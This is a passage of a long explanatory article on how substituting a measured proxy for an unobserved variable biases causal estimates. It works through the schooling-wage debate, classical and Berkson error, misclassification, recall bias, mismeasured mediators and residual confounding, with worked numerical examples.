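# When substituting a measured proxy for an unobserved variable biases causal conclusions

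## What a proxy is and what bias means

A proxy is a measured variable that an analyst uses in place of the target variable, which is the one the analyst cares about but which is unobserved. For example, self-reported exercise can be a proxy for actual exercise, the average radiation dose on an island for the dose that one islander received, a benchmark score for what an AI system can do, and a reward signal for what the system's developers want. The substitution is often harmless. But when the analyst is estimating a causal effect, meaning what a treatment (such as a drug, a policy, or an extra year of school) does to an outcome, it can cause an error that more data will not reduce.

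Economists have argued for about fifty years over one such case, the effect of schooling on wages. Surveys record schooling and wages but not ability, which here means roughly whatever lets one person earn more than another with the same schooling. If abler people stay in school longer and would have earned more anyway, the wage gap between graduates and dropouts mixes the effect of schooling with the effect of ability.

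A test score is the obvious proxy for ability. Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, used IQ scores this way in a study of 1,362 young American men and their hourly wages in 1969. Among men of the same age, each extra year of school was associated with a wage about 2.2% higher, which fell to 1.4% when the regression included IQ. Among men with the same work experience, the figures were 6.5% and 5.9%. The age-based figures are lower because men with more schooling have had less time at work than others their age. Including IQ lowered the two estimates by similar amounts, 0.8 and 0.6 of a percentage point, but that was over a third of the first estimate and under a tenth of the second. Griliches came to think that much of the work on the percentage of ability bias, including his own, had been "somewhat misdirected".

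Perhaps none of these four numbers is the effect of schooling. An IQ score is not the same as ability, and we need some definitions to work out what difference that makes.

### What an effect is

A causal effect is the difference that an intervention would make. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) defines the average causal effect as the expected increase in the outcome per unit of controlled increase in the treatment. "Controlled" means that somebody sets the treatment from outside, instead of looking for people who already have it. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) writes the distribution of outcomes under such an intervention as P(y | do(x)). The ordinary conditional probability, P(y | x), describes outcomes among people who happen to have x. For example, wages among people who chose to stay in school for twelve years follow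 P(y | x). If a government kept everyone in school for twelve years, wages would follow P(y | do(x)) and could be a good deal lower.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without an extra year of schooling. *Causal Returns to Education* (Patrinos and Psacharopoulos, 2025) compares this difficulty to the one in clinical medicine. Randomisation avoids the problem for averages. If a lottery decides who gets the treatment, winners and losers have the same average ability, family income and other characteristics settled before the lottery, apart from chance differences. Any later difference in average wages beyond what chance would produce is then an effect of winning.

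Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2024), in *The Impact of Secondary School Subsidies on Career Trajectories*, ran such a lottery. In 2008 they gave full scholarships to 682 adolescents, drawn at random from 2,064 in rural Ghana who had been admitted to a public high school but could not pay the fee. Winners went on to get 1.26 more years of secondary school than non-winners. The scholarships had no significant effect on average earnings up to 2019. By 2023 women who had won were earning about 30% more than women who had not, while men showed no significant gain at any point. Because the lottery randomised scholarships rather than schooling, these are effects of the offer, averaged over all winners, including those who would have found the money anyway (45% of non-winners eventually got a secondary education). By 2023 the researchers had also lost touch with around a fifth of the sample.

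Trials like this are rare in education, as Patrinos and Psacharopoulos point out, and most estimates come from people whose schooling nobody assigned. Suppose that wages follow the equation

log wage = α + β · schooling + γ · ability + u

where β is the effect of a year of school, γ the effect of a point of ability, and u everything else, unrelated to either. If the analyst leaves ability out, then with enough data the estimated effect of schooling settles at

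β + γ · cov(ability, schooling) / var(schooling).

The fraction is how much ability rises, in the sample, with each extra year of school. Griliches illustrates this with the convenient values β = 0.10, γ = 0.01, standard deviations of 3 years for schooling and 15 points for ability, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two. Ability then rises by 0.5 × 15 / 3 = 2.5 points per year of school, and the estimate converges to 0.10 + 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.125. If a lottery had assigned schooling, the fraction would be zero and the estimate would converge to 0.10, so the extra 0.025 is bias.

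The bias could also be negative. Griliches works through a simple model in which people choose their schooling to maximise lifetime wealth. In its plainest form, abler people leave school earlier because they give up more wages for each year they stay, and this makes the fraction negative. Few people would think this is the whole story, but it shows that the direction of the bias depends on what we assume about behaviour.

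### Causal diagrams and adjustment

Formulas like the one above depend on assumptions about what causes what. A causal diagram shows these assumptions, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Adjusting for a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, or approximating that comparison by adding the variable to a regression. Whether adjustment helps depends on the variable's position in the diagram.

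In the diagram *schooling ← ability → wages*, ability is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment (schooling) and the outcome (wages). Even if schooling had no effect on wages, the two would be correlated because of ability. Adjusting for ability removes this confounding, and if there is no other confounding, the remaining association is the effect of schooling on wages.

When schooling raises wages by helping people get government jobs, the job is a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. In the Ghanaian trial, female scholarship winners were 6.7 percentage points more likely than other women to hold a government job by 2023, which doubled the rate. Women in such jobs earned about three times as much as other women with earnings. An analyst who compared only women in the same kind of job would leave this part of the scholarship's effect on earnings out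 of the estimate.

Adjusting for a common effect can create bias, as in schooling → hired ← ability → wages. Suppose that having a degree is unrelated to being very able in the population, and that a firm hires anyone who has a degree or is very able. Inside the firm, every worker without a degree is very able, while those with degrees vary in ability. Someone who studies only the firm's staff will therefore compare degree holders with an unusually able group and underestimate the effect of a degree on wages. The comparison is unbiased across the whole population, but restricting it to the firm's staff amounts to adjusting for being hired, which creates the bias.

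Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable was fixed before the treatment. The variable may be a common effect of two unobserved variables, one of which influences the treatment and the other the outcome. Adjusting for it creates an association between those two variables, and through them between the treatment and the outcome.

A proxy appears in these diagrams as a separate point, usually with an arrow to it from its target variable. Adjusting for a test score instead of ability leaves some of the confounding by ability in place.

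### Bias and noise

Bias is the part of an estimate's error that remains however large the sample grows. The rest is noise, which depends on who happened to be sampled and shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

In the earlier illustration, estimates converge to 0.125, but the true value is 0.10. Suppose that individual log wages scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.6. With 100 people, the standard error (the typical size of the noise) is 0.6 / (3 × √100) = 0.02, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.085 to 0.165, which is wide but contains the true value. With 10,000 people, it runs from about 0.121 to 0.129. The true value is now well outside the interval, yet most readers will find the larger study far more convincing.

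Proxies produce errors that a larger sample does not remove. Pearl shows that if W is a noisy measure of a confounder, adjusting for W leaves the estimate biased "regardless of sample size". The first of five myths about measurement error in epidemiology listed in *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) is that more observations solve the problem. Extra observations make the estimate more precise without removing its bias, and recovering the precision lost to a very unreliable measure can take fifty times as many people or more.

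The choice of what to adjust for can also change an estimate's precision without changing its bias. In the cases Cinelli and colleagues describe, adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome tends to make the estimate more precise, while adjusting for one that affects only the treatment tends to make it less precise. Neither adjustment changes the value the estimate converges to as the sample grows.

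With real data, nobody knows the true value, so nobody can calculate the bias directly. Careful studies of the return to schooling have reached very different results. Blackburn and Neumark (1993), in *Are OLS Estimates of the Return to Schooling Biased Downward?*, found that ability proxies lowered the estimated return and that allowing for error in the proxies lowered it further. Kejriwal, Li and Totty (2021), in *The Efficacy of Ability Proxies for Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, used repeated observations of the same Americans to model unmeasured skills directly. They estimated a return of 3.9–4.9% a year, compared with about 8% from ordinary regression, and the usual ability proxies accounted for very little of the gap. Patrinos and Psacharopoulos found a difference in the opposite direction. Over 182 estimates, ordinary regression averaged 7.0%, while methods that use outside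 influences on schooling, such as changes in compulsory-schooling laws, averaged 9.7%. Part of that difference may arise because such laws change the schooling of people who would otherwise have left, and their return may be unusual.

Even the studies of compulsory-schooling laws are in dispute. *The returns to education*, a survey by Clark and Nielsen (2026), covers 79 estimates that average 8.2%. Clark and Nielsen think selective publication has inflated this average and that the true figure is 0–3%. *The Returns to Education*, a comment on that survey by Crawfurd (2026), applies the standard corrections to the same data and gets 5–6%. Crawfurd's estimate seems more credible because methods with quite different assumptions mostly give similar results, though one of them gave 2.6% in its default form.

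### The kinds of measurement error

How a proxy misses its target matters as much as how far. In classical error the proxy equals the target variable plus independent noise:

proxy = target + error.

An imprecise instrument behaves this way, and so does a test that some people sit on a good day and others on a bad one. Berkson error turns the equation round:

target = proxy + error,

with the error independent of the proxy. According to *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*, it arises when researchers assign one value, usually the group's mean, to every member of a group with similar exposure. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* uses the example of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident. Each islander gets the island's average dose, and the true doses scatter around it. An economist who gave every pupil the average ability of his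 or her school would be making an error of the Berkson kind.

Classical error and Berkson error can look much the same on a scatter plot. Under classical error, however, the highest scores partly reflect good luck, so the true ability of the people who got them tends to be closer to the average than their scores are. Under Berkson error, the true values in a group with a high assigned value average exactly that value.

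Reliability puts a number on classical error. It is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the target variable, and it lies between 0 and 1:

reliability = var(target) / var(proxy) = 1 − var(error) / var(proxy).

A test with a standard deviation of 15 has a variance of 225. If measurement error accounts for 67.5 of that, reliability is 1 − 67.5/225 = 0.7, and a typical score is off by about 8 points. Griliches estimated a reliability of 0.7 for the IQ scores in his data and 0.5 for a test of knowledge about the world of work.

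Those figures are less certain than they look. Griliches inferred them from how the scores related to the earnings the young men could expect in their intended occupations, so anything in an IQ score unrelated to those earnings counted as error. By this standard, a test can give nearly the same score each time a person takes it and still be an unreliable measure of whatever employers pay for. The figure for IQ also varied between about 0.66 and 0.77 when he changed the model.

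Reliability also doesn't show what the error depends on. Error is nondifferential if, given the target variable, it does not depend on the other variables in the analysis. For a proxy w of a target z, with treatment x and outcome y, Pearl writes this as P(w | x, y, z) = P(w | z). Error that does depend on another variable in the analysis is differential. For example, when a study asks people about their past, those with a disease may recall an exposure differently from those without it, so the error depends on the outcome. Error can be differential even if the proxy is measured before the outcome occurs. van Smeden and colleagues give the example of family history of disease, which people with a strong history remember more accurately. These people are also more likely to fall ill later, so the error is related to the outcome.

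When the proxy is a test score, the worry is that the treatment, schooling, affects it. Griliches separates early tests from "late" ones, whose results depend on the schooling a person already has. In Ghana, five years after a scholarship lottery, winners scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than non-winners on practical mathematics and reading questions, so schooling can raise such scores. The case is weaker for IQ and similar tests. Kejriwal and colleagues report that research has found little evidence that education raises measured cognitive ability.

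Better testing would not settle what "ability" means, and its causal role depends on that meaning. If it means what a child brought to school, it is a confounder, and schooling has already affected the scores on a late test. If it means the skill an adult brings to a job, schooling helped to produce it, so it is partly a mediator. Griliches allows that the unobserved variable might equally be energy or motivation. The same test scores are compatible with all of these readings, so the analyst has to decide whether the missing variable is a cause, mediator, confounder or outcome, and then ask what else affects the proxy.

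## When the proxy stands for the cause or for an intermediate step

Wage equations usually treat years of schooling as known, but surveys record what people report, and people forget, round up or count a course they never finished. Recorded schooling is then a proxy for actual schooling, which is the unobserved treatment. To isolate the effect of this measurement error, suppose for now that nothing confounds schooling and wages, so that accurate records would let us estimate the effect of schooling correctly.

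### Attenuation

Let the outcome depend on the target variable with slope β, and let the proxy contain classical error:

outcome = α + β · target + u

proxy = target + error

A regression of the outcome on the proxy estimates the slope as cov(outcome, proxy) / var(proxy). The error is unrelated to both the target and u, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at β · var(target). But it does add to the variance of the proxy. With enough data, the estimate therefore settles at

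β · var(target) / var(proxy) = β · reliability.

Suppose β is 0.5, the target's variance is 6 and the error's variance is 4. Reliability is then 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6, and the estimate converges to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Statisticians use the term "attenuation" for this shrinkage towards zero. The errors spread people out along the horizontal axis without changing their outcomes, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one.

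Epidemiologists often report an odds ratio, the odds of disease among exposed people divided by the odds among unexposed people, so 1 means no association. Classical error pulls this ratio towards 1 in much the same way, according to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*. *Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC), describes a Spanish study of smoking that fits this pattern. Interviewers questioned 1,219 people with bladder cancer and 1,271 without it, and rated the quality of each interview. The odds ratio for smoking was 3.20 (95% interval 1.13–9.04) in the poor interviews and 7.70 (3.64–16.30) in the best ones. The intervals overlap, and the poorer interviews tended to come from older and less healthy people, so attenuation may not explain the whole difference.

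Correcting for attenuation can matter a lot for policy. A pooled European study of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses, found that lung cancer risk rose by 8.4% for every 100 becquerels per cubic metre. According to *Lung cancer incidence attributable to residential radon exposure in Finland*, correcting for error in the radon measurements raised that figure to 16% (95% interval 5–31%). *Lung cancer mortality attributable to residential radon in Germany* bases its estimate of radon deaths on the corrected figure, and using the uncorrected one would have cut that estimate by nearly half.

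Bias depends on the reliability of the comparison, which can be much lower than the reliability of the questionnaire. *Estimates of the Economic Returns to Schooling from a New Sample* (Ashenfelter and Krueger, 1994) compared the wages of identical twins with different schooling, so that inherited ability would cancel out. But twins usually have similar schooling, so most of the true variation in schooling cancels out too. For illustration, suppose recorded schooling has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, and twins' records correlate at 0.75. The difference between two twins' records then has a variance of 0.5. Error accounts for 0.2 of this, so the reliability of the difference is only 0.6.

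Ashenfelter and Krueger collected several reports of each twin's schooling and used them to correct for misreporting. They estimated the return to a year of school at 12–16% and concluded that misreporting had lowered the uncorrected estimates but ability had not raised them. *Biases in Twin Estimates of the Return to Schooling* (1994) objects that the better-educated twin may also be the abler one. Misreporting attenuates the whole slope, including any part due to ability, so correcting for it also enlarges any ability bias. The high corrected return is therefore weak evidence that ability bias is absent.

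### A correction that changed the conclusion

Researchers with the US Women's Health Initiative studied whether women who consume more energy get more breast cancer after menopause. They found no evident association when they measured energy intake with a food questionnaire. They then calibrated the questionnaire against a biomarker, which does not depend on memory. In *Regression calibration in nutritional epidemiology*, a 20% higher calibrated intake was associated with a 22% higher rate of breast cancer (95% interval 15–30%). The association disappeared when the researchers controlled for body mass index.

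This is a problem because calibration equations of this kind predict a woman's intake partly from her body mass index, as *Biomarker-calibrated energy and protein consumption and increased cancer risk among postmenopausal women* (2009) explains. The questionnaire may have hidden a real effect of eating more, which works by making women heavier. In that case body mass is a mediator, and controlling for it removes the effect the researchers were looking for. Or the calibrated figure may reflect a cancer risk associated with body mass for other reasons. The correction changed the conclusion, but the corrected result is weaker evidence about food than the narrow interval suggests.

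### Berkson error

Berkson error does not flatten a straight line. Substituting target = proxy + error into the equation for the outcome gives

outcome = α + β · proxy + (β · error + u).

The terms in brackets are unrelated to the proxy, so the estimated slope converges to β. The extra scatter makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

IARC gives the example of a study of lead and children's intelligence near a smelter. The researchers measured blood lead in a random sample of children, grouped all the children by how far they lived from the smelter, and assigned each child the group's average level. Some children had more lead than their group's average and some had less, but if each unit of lead has the same effect on IQ, these deviations cancel within every group and the line through the group averages has the right slope.

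The cancelling requires accurate averages. If each average comes from a handful of noisy readings, some classical error returns and causes some attenuation. The relation also has to be linear. When harm grows with the square of the dose, a group with half its members at a dose of 1 and half at 3 suffers an average harm of 5, although its average dose of 2 would cause a harm of only 4. IARC warns that if the error is correlated with other variables in the regression, it can distort the result in either direction. This could happen near the smelter if poorer children had more lead than their neighbours and the regression also included family income.

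### Yes-or-no treatments

Many treatments are binary. Classical error cannot describe mistakes in recording them, because someone who took a drug can only be misrecorded as not having taken it. But we can derive a similar formula. Let p be the share of people recorded as treated who were truly treated, and q the share of people recorded as untreated who were truly untreated. If the error is nondifferential, people with a wrong record have the same average outcome as others with the same true treatment.

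Suppose that treatment raises the average outcome by β. The recorded-treated group contains a share p of treated people, so its average is p · β above that of untreated people. The recorded-untreated group contains a share 1 − q of treated people, so its average is (1 − q) · β above. The difference between the two groups is

β · (p + q − 1).

When p and q are both 0.9, the estimate is 80% of the true effect. If the records carry no information, the estimate is zero, and if they are wrong often enough, it has the opposite sign from the true effect.

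How much a questionnaire shrinks the effect depends on how common the treatment or exposure is. If a questionnaire correctly identifies 90% of exposed people and 90% of unexposed people, and half of a group of 10,000 were exposed, then p and q are both 0.9 and the factor is 0.8. If only 500 of the 10,000 were exposed, the same questionnaire identifies 450 of them but wrongly flags 950 unexposed people, so p and the factor both fall to about 0.32. In that second group, a stricter questionnaire that found only 60% of exposed people but wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would shrink the effect much less, with a factor of 0.74. IARC therefore advises researchers who study rare exposures in the general population to worry more about false positives than about missed exposures.

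### Does nondifferential error only weaken effects?

Epidemiologists often infer from attenuation that if the error is nondifferential, the true effect is probably at least as large as the estimate. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* uses this inference to argue that studies with misclassified exposures are more likely to miss real effects than to report false ones. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* uses it to defend that evidence, and argues that error could exaggerate the association only if the error depended on the outcome, so understating every child's exposure would not exaggerate it.

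That is true if every measurement falls short by the same amount. But if every measurement were half the true value, the IQ difference per recorded unit would be twice the true one, even though the error had nothing to do with IQ. More generally, if

proxy = constant + k · target + error,

the estimated slope converges to β · reliability / k, which is larger than β whenever reliability exceeds k. Values of k below 1 are common in self-reports. In a study that IARC cites, men who ate 68 grams of protein a day reported about 55 on average, while men who ate 158 grams reported about 97. On a logarithmic scale, k was 0.67. In practice, according to IARC, the random part of the error in reports of diet and exercise is often so large that the estimate still comes out too low. But that is a fact about those questionnaires, and it may not hold for a proxy with little noise.

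A treatment with more than two levels raises another problem. Suppose 900 people are split equally among no dose, a low dose and a high dose, with true mean outcomes of 0, 0 and 10, so the low dose has no effect. If a third of the high-dose people, selected without regard to their outcomes, are recorded as low-dose, the recorded low-dose group contains 300 people with a mean of 0 and 100 with a mean of 10. Its mean is therefore 1,000/400 = 2.5. The table also gives the result if the same people are recorded as having had no dose.

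| Recorded dose | Mean outcome, accurate records | A third of high doses recorded as low | A third of high doses recorded as none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Low | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| High | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Slope per step in dose | 5 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

The overall slope is too small in both cases, as is commonly expected. But if the records list high doses as low, a harmless low dose looks harmful, and a regulator might ban it. If they list high doses as zero, the low dose looks protective.

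Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, published examples of this kind, including two in which the overall trend reversed. *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction* (1994) shows that nondifferential error cannot reverse the trend if the mean outcome consistently rises (or falls) with the true dose and the average recorded dose also rises with the true dose. In the table's last column, the average recorded dose is 1.33 steps for people on the high dose and 1 for people on the low dose, so the slope stays positive. It would turn negative only if the records listed more than three quarters of the high-dose group as having had no dose. Meeting the condition guarantees only the direction of the overall trend, so the estimate for a particular dose can still be misleading.

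The shape of a relation can matter as much as its direction, as a dispute about salt shows. Several studies had found a J-shaped relation between sodium intake and mortality, with higher death rates among people who ate either very little salt or a lot. He, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Errors in estimating usual sodium intake by the Kawasaki formula*, compared two measures of intake in the same people. *Salt and cardiovascular disease in PURE* describes their results for 2,974 participants, in whom mortality rose in a straight line with sodium intake averaged over three to seven 24-hour urine collections. The relation became J-shaped when the researchers estimated intake with the Kawasaki formula, which uses sodium concentrations. Using only the first 24-hour collection also changed the shape.

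In *Errors in application of the Kawasaki formula to estimate sodium intake*, Graudal (2019) disputes both the use of the formula and the interpretation of the data. Still, the people and deaths were the same under every measure, so the J-shape in this sample seems to depend on how one measures salt intake. It is less clear whether the straight line holds at very low intakes, since few people eat so little salt.

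Even where attenuation applies, it describes an average over many studies. Van Smeden and colleagues point out that a single study can overestimate the effect by chance, and that small, noisy studies that reach statistical significance are likely to.

### Recall bias

Differential error can bias an estimate in either direction. The standard example is recall bias, which arises mainly in case–control studies. These studies compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who do not (controls), and often ask both groups about past exposures after the cases have been diagnosed. Someone with cancer has usually thought hard about what might have caused it, while a healthy person may have forgotten that a neighbour once sprayed a field with pesticide.

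A small difference in recall between cases and controls can produce a sizeable false association. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases and 50 of 1,000 controls were exposed to a pesticide, so the true odds ratio is 1. In both groups, 90% of the exposed people report it. Among unexposed people, 5% of cases and 2% of controls falsely report exposure. About 93 cases and 64 controls therefore report exposure, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5.

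Recall bias can also hide a real effect. If 200 of the cases and 111 of the controls were exposed, the odds ratio is 2. But if the exposure is embarrassing, and only half of the exposed cases report it while 90% of the exposed controls do, about 100 people in each group report it and the association disappears. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* shows that bias towards the null is not guaranteed even when the error is approximately nondifferential.

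Researchers can sometimes check for recall bias. Before any of them developed melanoma, women in the Nurses' Health Study reported how easily they tanned, and they were asked again after some had developed it. According to CTSpedia's *Example of Differential Misclassification Bias*, the earlier answers showed no association with melanoma, and the apparent association in the later ones was probably due to women with melanoma exaggerating how badly they tanned.

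According to IARC, the Interphone study of mobile phones and brain tumours compared participants' reported phone use with phone companies' records. Cases and controls made similar mistakes overall, reporting about 0.81 times the true number of calls and 1.4 times their true length. For earlier periods, however, only cases seemed to overestimate their use, which could make phones look more dangerous than they are. This finding is tentative because few participants had records going back that far.

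### Mismeasured mediators

A proxy can also stand for a mediator. Suppose that a lottery awards scholarships, and that the scholarships raise earnings partly by giving people skills and partly in other ways, such as by giving them a certificate that employers like. Leaving out the constants,

skill = a · scholarship + e

earnings = c · scholarship + b · skill + u.

The indirect effect, through skill, is a · b, and the direct effect, through everything else, is c. The analyst does not observe skill and instead uses a test score with classical error.

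The lottery protects two quantities. The difference in average earnings between winners and losers is still the total effect, c + a · b, because it does not involve the test at all. The difference in average scores still equals a, because random error does not favour either group. But to estimate b, the regression compares people within the same arm of the trial, and there attenuation reduces the slope to r · b, where r is the reliability of the score within arms. This is lower than the reliability in the whole sample if the scholarship affects skill, because that part of the variation in skill is no longer available. The estimates therefore converge to

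indirect effect = r · a · b

direct effect = c + (1 − r) · a · b.

If the true indirect effect is 0.4, the true direct effect is 0.1 and r = 0.6, the estimated indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The estimated direct effect is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26. The total is still 0.5, but the direct effect now looks slightly larger than the indirect effect, when it is really a quarter of the size. A government reading these results might decide that certificates matter more than teaching. Even if the scholarship worked entirely through skill, the analysis would still show a direct effect of 0.16. *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data* derives the same result for genetic studies, where a false direct association remains unless the mediator's reliability is exactly 1.

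Measurement error in the treatment has the opposite effect from error in the mediator. In simulations in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, noise in the mediator led to an underestimate of the mediated effect, while noise in the treatment led to an overestimate. When the treatment is poorly measured, a variable that it affects provides extra information about who was treated, so the regression attributes some of the treatment's effect to that variable. *The trouble with triples* (2023) shows that measurement error can even make a variable with no causal relation to the outcome look like a partial mediator.

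These formulas assume that the relations are linear, that the effect of skill is the same in both arms, and that the error in the score is nondifferential. They also assume that nothing confounds skill and earnings, a strong assumption because the lottery assigns scholarships, not skill. If motivated people both learn more and earn more, the estimate of b will be biased upward, which might cancel or outweigh the attenuation. VanderWeele, Valeri and Ogburn (2012), in *The role of measurement error and misclassification in mediation analysis*, note that researchers had paid much less attention to measurement error than to this sort of confounding, and *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* makes the same point.

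Geneticists disagree about whether variants in one region of chromosome 15, which are associated with both smoking and lung cancer, cause cancer directly or only by making people smoke more. Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, found that each copy of a risk variant was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day, and argue that the effect runs through smoking. But cigarettes per day is a rough proxy for how much smoke a person takes in. *Lack of Associations of CHRNA5-A3-B4 Genetic Variants with Smoking Cessation Treatment Outcomes* reports that a variant in the region was associated with higher levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, but not significantly with cigarettes per day. The paper suggests that the region may also act on lung cancer in other ways, for example by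 directly changing how cells grow. That is possible, but if carriers draw more nicotine and smoke from each cigarette, an analysis that adjusts for cigarettes per day would show a direct effect even if there were none.

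## When the proxy stands for a confounder

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of a mediator leaves part of the indirect effect behind. Adjusting for an imperfect measure of a confounder likewise leaves part of the confounding behind. Let Z be the confounder and W its proxy:

treatment ← Z → outcome, with Z → W.

To block the path through Z, the analyst has to compare people with the same Z, but people with the same W can still differ in Z. Two men might both score 110 on an ability test, though one has sixteen years of schooling and the other has ten. If abler people stay in school longer, the man with more schooling is probably abler, and his score is more likely to understate his ability. He will therefore tend to earn more even if schooling has no effect on wages.

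Taken strictly, this is an objection to almost all adjustment. The blog post *Barren proxies* points out that nearly every variable in medicine is a proxy that affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. For example, pollution monitors weigh particles caught on a filter, which cannot harm anyone, and the blood in a glucose meter never returns to the body. The causal diagram is the same for an accurate measuring instrument and an inaccurate one, so we also need to know how closely the proxy tracks the confounder.

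### Residual confounding

Suppose that all the relations are linear and that Z, the treatment and the outcome each have a variance of 1:

treatment = a · Z + e

outcome = β · treatment + b · Z + u

W = Z + error.

The error is classical and W has reliability k, so the variance of W is 1/k. Without adjustment, the estimate converges to β + ab, so the bias is ab.

A regression that includes W uses only the part of the treatment that W does not predict. The slope of the treatment on W is a/(1/k) = ka, so the unpredicted part is treatment − ka · W. Its variance is 1 − ka², and its covariance with Z is a − ka = a(1 − k). The confounder therefore still rises by a(1 − k)/(1 − ka²) for each unit of the treatment that the regression compares. Each unit of Z adds b to the outcome, so

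bias after adjustment = ab(1 − k)/(1 − ka²).

Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias* (Steiner and Kim, 2016) derives a more general formula that reduces to this one when there is only one confounder.

In the numerator, a control with a reliability of 0.7 leaves 30% of the confounding, as most people would guess. The denominator makes the resulting bias larger. Adjusting for W also removes some of the variation in the treatment, so the remaining confounding is divided by less variation.

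Let a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and k = 0.7, and suppose the treatment has no effect. The bias is 0.30 without adjustment and 0.09/0.748 = 0.12 with it, so the adjustment removes 60% of the bias. The table gives the share of the bias that remains for other values.

| Reliability of the proxy | a = 0.3 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 61% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 40% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 15% | 37% |

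When the confounder largely determines who gets the treatment, adjusting for even a very good proxy leaves over a third of the bias. An analyst who knows the proxy's reliability, or has a second proxy, can work back from the biased estimate to the true effect.

Few analysts do this, and without it a large sample can make the remaining bias look like a real effect. In the example, the standard error is about 0.10 with 100 people, and the false effect of 0.12 is statistically significant in roughly one sample in five. With 1,000 people, it is significant about 95% of the time. With 10,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.14, and a reader will probably conclude that the treatment works "after controlling for" the confounder.

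Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated this mistake using ice cream sales and swimming pool drownings. Both rise on hot days, but ice cream does not cause drowning. In 120 simulated summer days, sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49, which fell to −0.02 when they adjusted for the recorded temperature. When they adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the correlation was still 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a significant false association in 92% of the runs. A reliability of 0.40 is low, but it is typical of a single survey question, and a scale made of six such questions would reach 0.8.

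They also calculated how often a standard test would report an effect when the confounder explained the whole association. A valid test would do so 5% of the time.

| Sample size | Correlation of the confounder with predictor and outcome | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
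| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rates are highest in the largest samples, even though confounding is weakest there. They also peak at moderate reliabilities, usually between 0.3 and 0.7. In these calculations the predictor is as noisy as the control, so when reliability is close to zero the test detects almost no effects, real or spurious.

The table shows how often researchers would report a false effect, not how large the effect would look. In the case with the 76% rate, the false partial correlation is only about 0.015. A reader who asks whether an effect is big enough to matter would dismiss it, but in many papers, researchers only test whether a coefficient differs from zero.

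### When adjusting for the proxy is enough

In *A simplified and robust proxy-based approach for overcoming unmeasured confounding*, Kottler and Cochran (2025) show that if the confounder affects the outcome linearly, the bias is the product of how strongly the confounder affects the outcome and how much the confounder differs between treated and untreated people with the same proxy value. The bias is therefore zero if either factor is zero.

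*Proxy variables and nonparametric identification of causal effects* (de Luna, Fowler and Johansson, 2016) gives formal conditions under which adjusting for a proxy is enough. It describes two types of proxy, and both require treated and untreated people at every value of the proxy.

With a Type I proxy, the confounder adds no information about the treatment once we know the proxy, and the proxy adds no information about the outcome once we know the confounder. The simplest way to get such a proxy is to assign the treatment based on it. In one example, a caseworker interviews an unemployed person, predicts how long that person would take to find a job without a training programme, and assigns places according to this prediction, the characteristics on file and an element of chance. This works even if the prediction is a poor guide to how employable people are. Among people with the same file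 and the same prediction, places depend only on chance, so trainees and others are equally employable on average.

It does matter if the caseworker also acts on an impression that never enters the prediction, and De Luna and colleagues accept that this is hard to rule out. Doctors, for example, decide whether to admit an older patient with chest pain partly on what they see, and only some of that reaches the hospital record. If two patients have identical records, the sicker one is therefore more likely to be admitted. Kottler and Cochran say that in several earlier studies of admissions, the usual adjustment made admission look harmful, while a fuller model of the unrecorded illness made it look beneficial. They note that the second result fits clinical expectations better. This is somewhat reassuring, though researchers are also more likely to stop looking for errors once they get the answer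 they expected.

With a Type II proxy, once we know the proxy and the treatment, also knowing the confounder doesn't help us predict the outcome. Suppose a bank sets interest rates using only a customer's credit score and whether the customer came through a broker. Careful people may have better scores and may also be less likely to use brokers. But among customers with the same score, carefulness can affect the interest rate only through broker use, so comparing these customers gives the effect of using a broker, even if the score is a bad measure of carefulness.

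De Luna and colleagues' own example is less convincing. It concerns job-training grants to manufacturing firms in Michigan, and the outcome is the share of items a firm has to scrap. They suggest that the previous year's scrap rate may be a Type II proxy for a firm's unobserved productivity, which would mean that two firms with the same scrap rate in 1987 had the same expected rate in 1988, however productive they were. But if one firm is normally much more productive and had a bad year in 1987, we would expect its scrap rate to fall in 1988. De Luna and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the result is to this assumption.

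Econometrics textbooks usually state the condition in terms of what the proxy misses. Write

Z = constant + φ · proxy + remainder.

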